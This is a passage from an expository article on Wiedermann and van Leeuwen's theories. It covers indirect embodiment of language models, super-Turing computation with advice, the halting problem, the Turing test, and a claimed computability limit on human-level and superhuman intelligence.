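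None of this settles whether the models understand what they write. French thought a machine with only second-hand knowledge could still hold a useful conversation. He compared it to an unmarried priest who gives good marriage advice after years of talking to couples.

### Language models as indirectly embodied

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, also treated second-hand knowledge as a real but limited connection to the world. They were responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had argued that language models act without any intelligence or understanding. They objected that language models extract meaning from patterns in text, which already requires some aspects of intelligence. They also argued that the models partly fit 4E cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain.

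The four Es stand for embodied, embedded, enacted and extended, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen claimed that language models have each property indirectly. The models are indirectly embodied because people with bodies wrote about the world they perceived. They are indirectly embedded because they learn words in contexts from real life. Their output is indirectly enacted when it leads users to act, and the user's prompt indirectly extends the models into a particular situation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen called the result "illusory intelligence", and added that this is often better than no intelligence.

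They also credited the models with "illusory wisdom", defining wisdom as the correct use of knowledge in effective behaviour that creates practical and ethical value. This is a low bar, since they counted an automatic door as wise if it opens when needed and never closes on anyone. They advised users who doubt a model's answer to ask it for an explanation or alternative arguments, which should reveal whether the wisdom is well founded. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, so a mistake can affect both.

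In the 2024 essay, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen traced some of the models' errors to their lack of contact with the world. A model that cannot observe anything directly has no independent way to check its facts. The Czech paper suggests a remedy, because a model that could run searches or request experiments would choose some of its own input, as Wiedermann thought a mind must.

The 2023 report softens the 2008 position. A body still matters, but it can belong to the people who wrote the training text. This eases a conflict in Wiedermann's earlier work, where he held that understanding requires a body but proposed to check for it by asking questions. A language model can tell many short stories about keys without having held one. Either the stories prove understanding and the model does not need a body of its own, or it does need one and asking questions is not a sufficient check. The word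 "illusory" leaves room for something between the two, but Wiedermann and van Leeuwen did not say how much bodily experience would make illusory intelligence real. In 2024 they doubted that machines would ever have human empathy or conscious experience. Wiedermann's 2008 agent was supposed to develop both, though he defined them there by what the agent could do.

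## How much computing power a human-level mind needs

Wiedermann's embodied agent is a design for how a mind might work. In separate research, much of it with van Leeuwen, he asked how powerful a computer a mind must be. He applied the results to human intelligence in *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence*, published in *Cognitive Computation* in 2012. He argued that minds can be super-Turing, meaning they can solve problems that no Turing machine can, and that human-level intelligence has an upper limit that artificial intelligence will not exceed.

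Wiedermann started from computationalism and from three properties that he thought every full cognitive system has: it interacts with its surroundings, it evolves over generations, and its operation has no fixed end. An ordinary Turing machine has none of these. It receives its whole input in advance, follows one program and erases everything before the next run, so it cannot even follow the rule "if you accepted the last message, reject this one".

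### Finite minds and evolving minds

Wiedermann modelled a cognitive system of fixed size as an interactive finite transducer, a machine with finitely many states that turns an endless stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push lets one person through and locks it again. A brain has far more states, but Wiedermann held that the number is still finite. He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can store at most about 10³¹ bits.

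Wiedermann avoided using a Turing machine here because a model stronger than the thing it represents exaggerates that thing's power. For example, a Turing machine can imitate a bacterium but, unlike a bacterium, has unlimited memory.

A transducer can learn only within its fixed set of states. To model growth beyond that set, Wiedermann used an evolving automaton, which is an infinite sequence of interactive finite transducers. Only one transducer works at a time, and a schedule determines when the next one takes over. Each transducer keeps some of the previous one's states, and with them some of its information. A transducer can represent a stable period in the history of a species or in the life of an individual. There need not be an algorithm that generates the sequence or the schedule, so the computation is non-uniform.

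An equivalent model, the interactive Turing machine with advice, keeps a single machine but lets its program change. It has ports for endless input and output, plus an extra tape on which outside information, called advice, appears on request. The advice may be uncomputable, but it depends only on how many symbols the machine has read, not on what they are. Without this restriction, the advice could contain the answer to whatever problem the machine was working on.

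All of the extra power comes from the advice. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2002) pointed out in *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems* that a machine does not pass the Turing limit just by interacting and running endlessly, because a Turing machine could still compute every step.

Evolving automata and machines with advice can simulate each other. To imitate an evolving automaton, the machine receives a description of each new transducer as advice when the automaton switches to it. A machine with advice has used only a finite stretch of tape at any moment, so a large enough transducer can imitate it until it needs more tape or receives new advice. The next transducer then takes over.

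The idea came from everyday computers, whose owners keep adding data, replacing parts and upgrading software. In 2001 van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, proposed that interactive Turing machines with advice can describe any computation, including interactive and non-uniform computation. Wiedermann's journal paper calls this proposal the extended Turing machine paradigm and applies it to minds. His argument combines theorems with theses, claims that cannot be proved because they involve informal notions such as "cognitive system".

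| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A finite cognitive system is equivalent to an interactive finite transducer | Thesis |
| Evolving automata and interactive Turing machines with advice can simulate each other | Theorem |
| These models cover every computational process | Thesis |
| Cognitive systems in general are equivalent to these models | Thesis |
| With suitable advice, a machine can solve the halting problem | Theorem |
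| There are infinite hierarchies in which machines with more advice solve more problems | Theorem |
| The power of human-level intelligence does not exceed the class Σ₂ | Thesis |

Wiedermann also listed the super-Turing power of cognitive systems as a proposition. It follows from the halting theorem only given the thesis that cognitive systems are equivalent to machines with advice, so it is no more certain than that thesis.

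### Solving the halting problem with advice

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Running the program is not enough to settle the question, because a program that is still going after a million steps might stop at the next.

Advice can fill the gap. Suppose there are only five programs of a certain size, and they take no input:

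| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| A | Stops after 4 steps |
| B | Never stops |
| C | Stops after 12 steps |
| D | Stops after 7 steps |
| E | Never stops |

The advice for this size is program C, the one that runs longest before stopping. To check whether E ever stops, the machine runs E and C side by side, one step of each at a time. C stops after 12 steps, while E is still going. No program of this size that stops runs longer than C, so E will never stop. If the question is about D, the machine runs D alongside C in the same way, and D stops after 7 steps.

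The same advice works for all five programs, so it depends only on their size. It is short because it is a single program, not a list of answers. The general proof in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's *Non-Classical Turing Machines* (2017) works the same way but counts a program and its input together.

The advice is hard to get, because anyone who picks out C must already know that B and E never stop, which is the problem the advice was supposed to solve. Waiting for the slowest program to stop is hopeless too, because the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of program size. Wiedermann reported that a two-symbol Turing machine with five states, started on an empty tape, can run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and one with six states can run for more than 10²⁸⁷⁹.

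### What a finite conversation can show

The Turing test requires none of this extra power. If a conversation has 2,000 characters, including spaces, and each is one of 100 symbols, there are 100²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, possible transcripts. A finite table could contain a suitable reply for every situation in them, and a finite transducer could look up the replies. Passing the test therefore cannot show that a machine is super-Turing. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accepted the general point in 2001, when they wrote that standard Turing machines can perform any finite portion of a computation by a machine with a limited lifespan.

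Several writers have used such tables to criticise the test. *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (Łupkowski, 2024) discusses the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of a planet-sized gramophone with recorded answers to all possible questions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge could type in an hour. Both machines would pass the test, but few people would say either one thinks.

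Łupkowski replied that Turing never meant his test as a definition of intelligence. He also doubted that a complete table is possible, citing a result he and Andrzej Wiśniewski had proved about question games with unlimited rounds. If the language contains a question with infinitely many possible answers that no algorithm can list, a persistent interrogator can beat any machine, whether or not it thinks. But this result does not rule out Block's table, which only has to cover an hour of conversation.

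Physics rules out such a table. At Lloyd's limit, storing a single bit for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ transcripts would take about 10³⁹⁶⁹ kilograms of matter. Storing replies only to what the judge types would shrink the table, but it would still need about 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries if the judge typed half the characters. A real machine therefore has to generalise, producing suitable replies to remarks it has never stored. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Its success is good evidence that it has a compact method of producing replies, but not that the method resembles human thought.

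In theory, the cogitoid's weights can grow without limit, but a physical cogitoid could store only a limited number of digits for each one, which would make it a finite transducer. Its surroundings could extend its memory, however. In 2002 Wiedermann and van Leeuwen showed that a finite agent gains the power of an interactive Turing machine if it can leave marks in an unlimited environment and read them again later. They suggested that the invention of writing gave people this power.

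Even an exact measure of computing power would not explain how to build a machine that can talk. In *Answering Curious Questions about Artificial Intelligence*, Wiedermann (2015) used the evolving automaton to discuss computing power and his embodied agent to explain learning, language and thought. He added that a fully developed agent could lose all its sensors and limbs except those it needs for communication. It would still think with its internal models of the world, although it could no longer learn new physical skills. Such an agent could still take a text-only Turing test.

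### Where the advice would come from

The logician Martin Davis objected that claims of super-Turing power amount to little more than the observation that uncomputable inputs allow uncomputable outputs. The halting example fits this description, since the advice contains the hard part of the answer and the machine only has to extract it. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis also argued that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. A program can reproduce any finite record by listing it, so nobody could confirm from a person's behaviour that their mind was super-Turing.

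Wiedermann conceded much of this. He wrote that his proof is existential, meaning it shows that the right advice exists but not how to obtain it. He also wrote that nobody can deliberately use this power to solve a particular uncomputable problem. In 2002 he and van Leeuwen had already written that such a system would need a "cooperating environment" to supply the right information.

The remaining claim is that no fixed program can describe how minds and societies develop over unlimited time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen supported it by pointing out that human society develops unpredictably. But an unpredictable process can still be computable. For example, a short program can produce digits that look random to anyone who has not seen it. An endless series of truly random coin tosses would almost certainly be uncomputable, but also useless for working out which programs stop.

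Super-Turing power is also a poor measure of intelligence. According to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, a growing coral colony has in principle the same computational potential as human society, although the colony would have to grow exponentially to keep up.

Wiedermann hoped to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human thought goes beyond computation. Gödel's and Turing's results imply that no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians keep finding proofs. In 2002 Wiedermann and van Leeuwen answered that a community stores uncomputable information in its environment, and that this information serves as advice to each member. By 2012 Wiedermann had a more mundane explanation. He suggested that mathematicians search through known results and combine them, like the modules of a large program, into a "non-uniform proof", which works for one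 theorem and probably nothing else. The search can involve many people over several generations. Once the necessary results exist, several mathematicians may find the proof independently at about the same time.

This is a plausible account of mathematical research, but it does not require super-Turing power. If a statement has a proof in a given formal system, a Turing machine can find it, given enough time, by checking every possible proof in order of length. The machine cannot always establish that no proof exists, but mathematicians have no general method for this either. The account also leaves out Penrose's stronger claim that mathematicians can see the truth of some statements that cannot be proved in their formal system.

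### The proposed limit on human intelligence

Σ₂ belongs to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the logical form of the question. In the class Σ₁, the question is whether there is an *x* with some property that a program can check. The halting problem has this form, because it asks whether there is a number of steps after which a program stops. A problem is in Σ₂ if the answer for an input *n* is yes exactly when

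∃*x* ∀*y* *P*(*n*, *x*, *y*),

that is, when there is an *x* such that *P* holds for every *y*, where a program can check *P* in each case. One example is whether a program that runs for ever prints only finitely many symbols. The answer is yes if there is a moment *x* such that the program prints nothing at any later moment *y*.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann designed the red-green Turing machine, whose computing power matches Σ₂ exactly. It never halts, and each of its states is either red or green. It recognises an input if, from some point on, it stays in green states. To apply it to the halting problem, a programmer colours a program's halting state green, makes the machine loop there and colours every other state red. The machine settles on green exactly when the original program halts. Wiedermann compared the changes of colour to a person wavering between yes and no over a hard problem.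 But an observer who sees red cannot in general know whether green will ever follow, so the machine may never give a usable answer.

The limit does not follow from Wiedermann's model of minds, because that model allows any advice. For example, the advice after *n* symbols could be a single bit that is 1 if *n* belongs to some set of whole numbers outside Σ₂ and 0 if it does not. A machine that counts its input and reports the bit could then determine whether any given number belongs to the set, however complicated the set is. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen usually required the length of the advice to grow no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*², but a single bit meets this condition. In 2017 they linked Σ₂ specifically to machines with the halting advice. To obtain his limit, Wiedermann would have to assume that minds never receive anything more powerful than this advice from their surroundings.

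His evidence for the thesis was that Penrose and several other researchers had reached the same class. However, Penrose had suggested that human minds might be able to solve problems in Σ₂, which does not show that they cannot solve harder ones. The limit holds trivially for one person with a finite brain and a finite life, since a finite transducer is much weaker than Σ₂. The thesis is a substantial claim only about minds that evolve without end, and it has little support for those.

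Wiedermann concluded that superintelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems that human minds cannot solve even in principle, is unattainable. His hierarchy theorem allows for infinitely many levels above the human one, but he knew of no realistic way to obtain the advice they require. He argued that faster computers would not help, because no computable increase in speed can keep up with the longest running times in the halting problem. In 2015 he applied the same limit to a galaxy-sized intelligent gas cloud, inspired by Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. But he expected artificial systems to solve the problems humans can solve "substantially faster and more reliably" than people do. His argument therefore excludes only a narrow kind of superintelligence, since such systems could outperform people at every practical task without solving anything uncomputable.

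### Language models as finite transducers

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, applied the same scheme to language models and sketched the proofs. They argued that a trained model with fixed weights is equivalent to a finite transducer, because it stores finitely many numbers with limited precision. Conversely, for any finite transducer and any chosen input length, there is a language model that can imitate it on inputs up to that length.

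A language model can imitate a Turing machine that uses a limited amount of tape. In their construction, each combination of the machine's state and the contents of its tape counts as a word. A computation is a sentence in which each word determines the next, so predicting the next word is the same as computing the next step. But the vocabulary grows exponentially with the amount of tape, and a fixed model cannot cover an unlimited tape. They concluded that "No LLM is Turing complete", meaning that no LLM can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.

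*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses 2,027 rules to prove that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is Turing complete if its output can grow without limit and the model reads it back piece by piece, so that the text serves as an unlimited tape. In a Turing test, time and text are limited, so the finite description is still the relevant one. That description does not count against language models in particular, because by Wiedermann's thesis the person competing with the model is also a finite transducer.

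Wiedermann and van Leeuwen then considered a lineage, an infinite sequence of increasingly capable language models in which each builds on the knowledge of the last. They argued that a lineage is an evolving automaton, equivalent to an interactive Turing machine with advice. They called lineages super-Turing, meaning only that interactive Turing machines without advice cannot simulate them, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. A lineage that a company could deliberately build would indeed not solve such problems, but their result implies that, in theory, some lineage can simulate the machine with the halting advice and so solve the halting problem.

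They also concluded that generating knowledge is not, in general, an algorithmic process. That conclusion depends on an infinite lineage that no algorithm can produce. Companies have released only a finite number of language models, and one very large program could contain them all.
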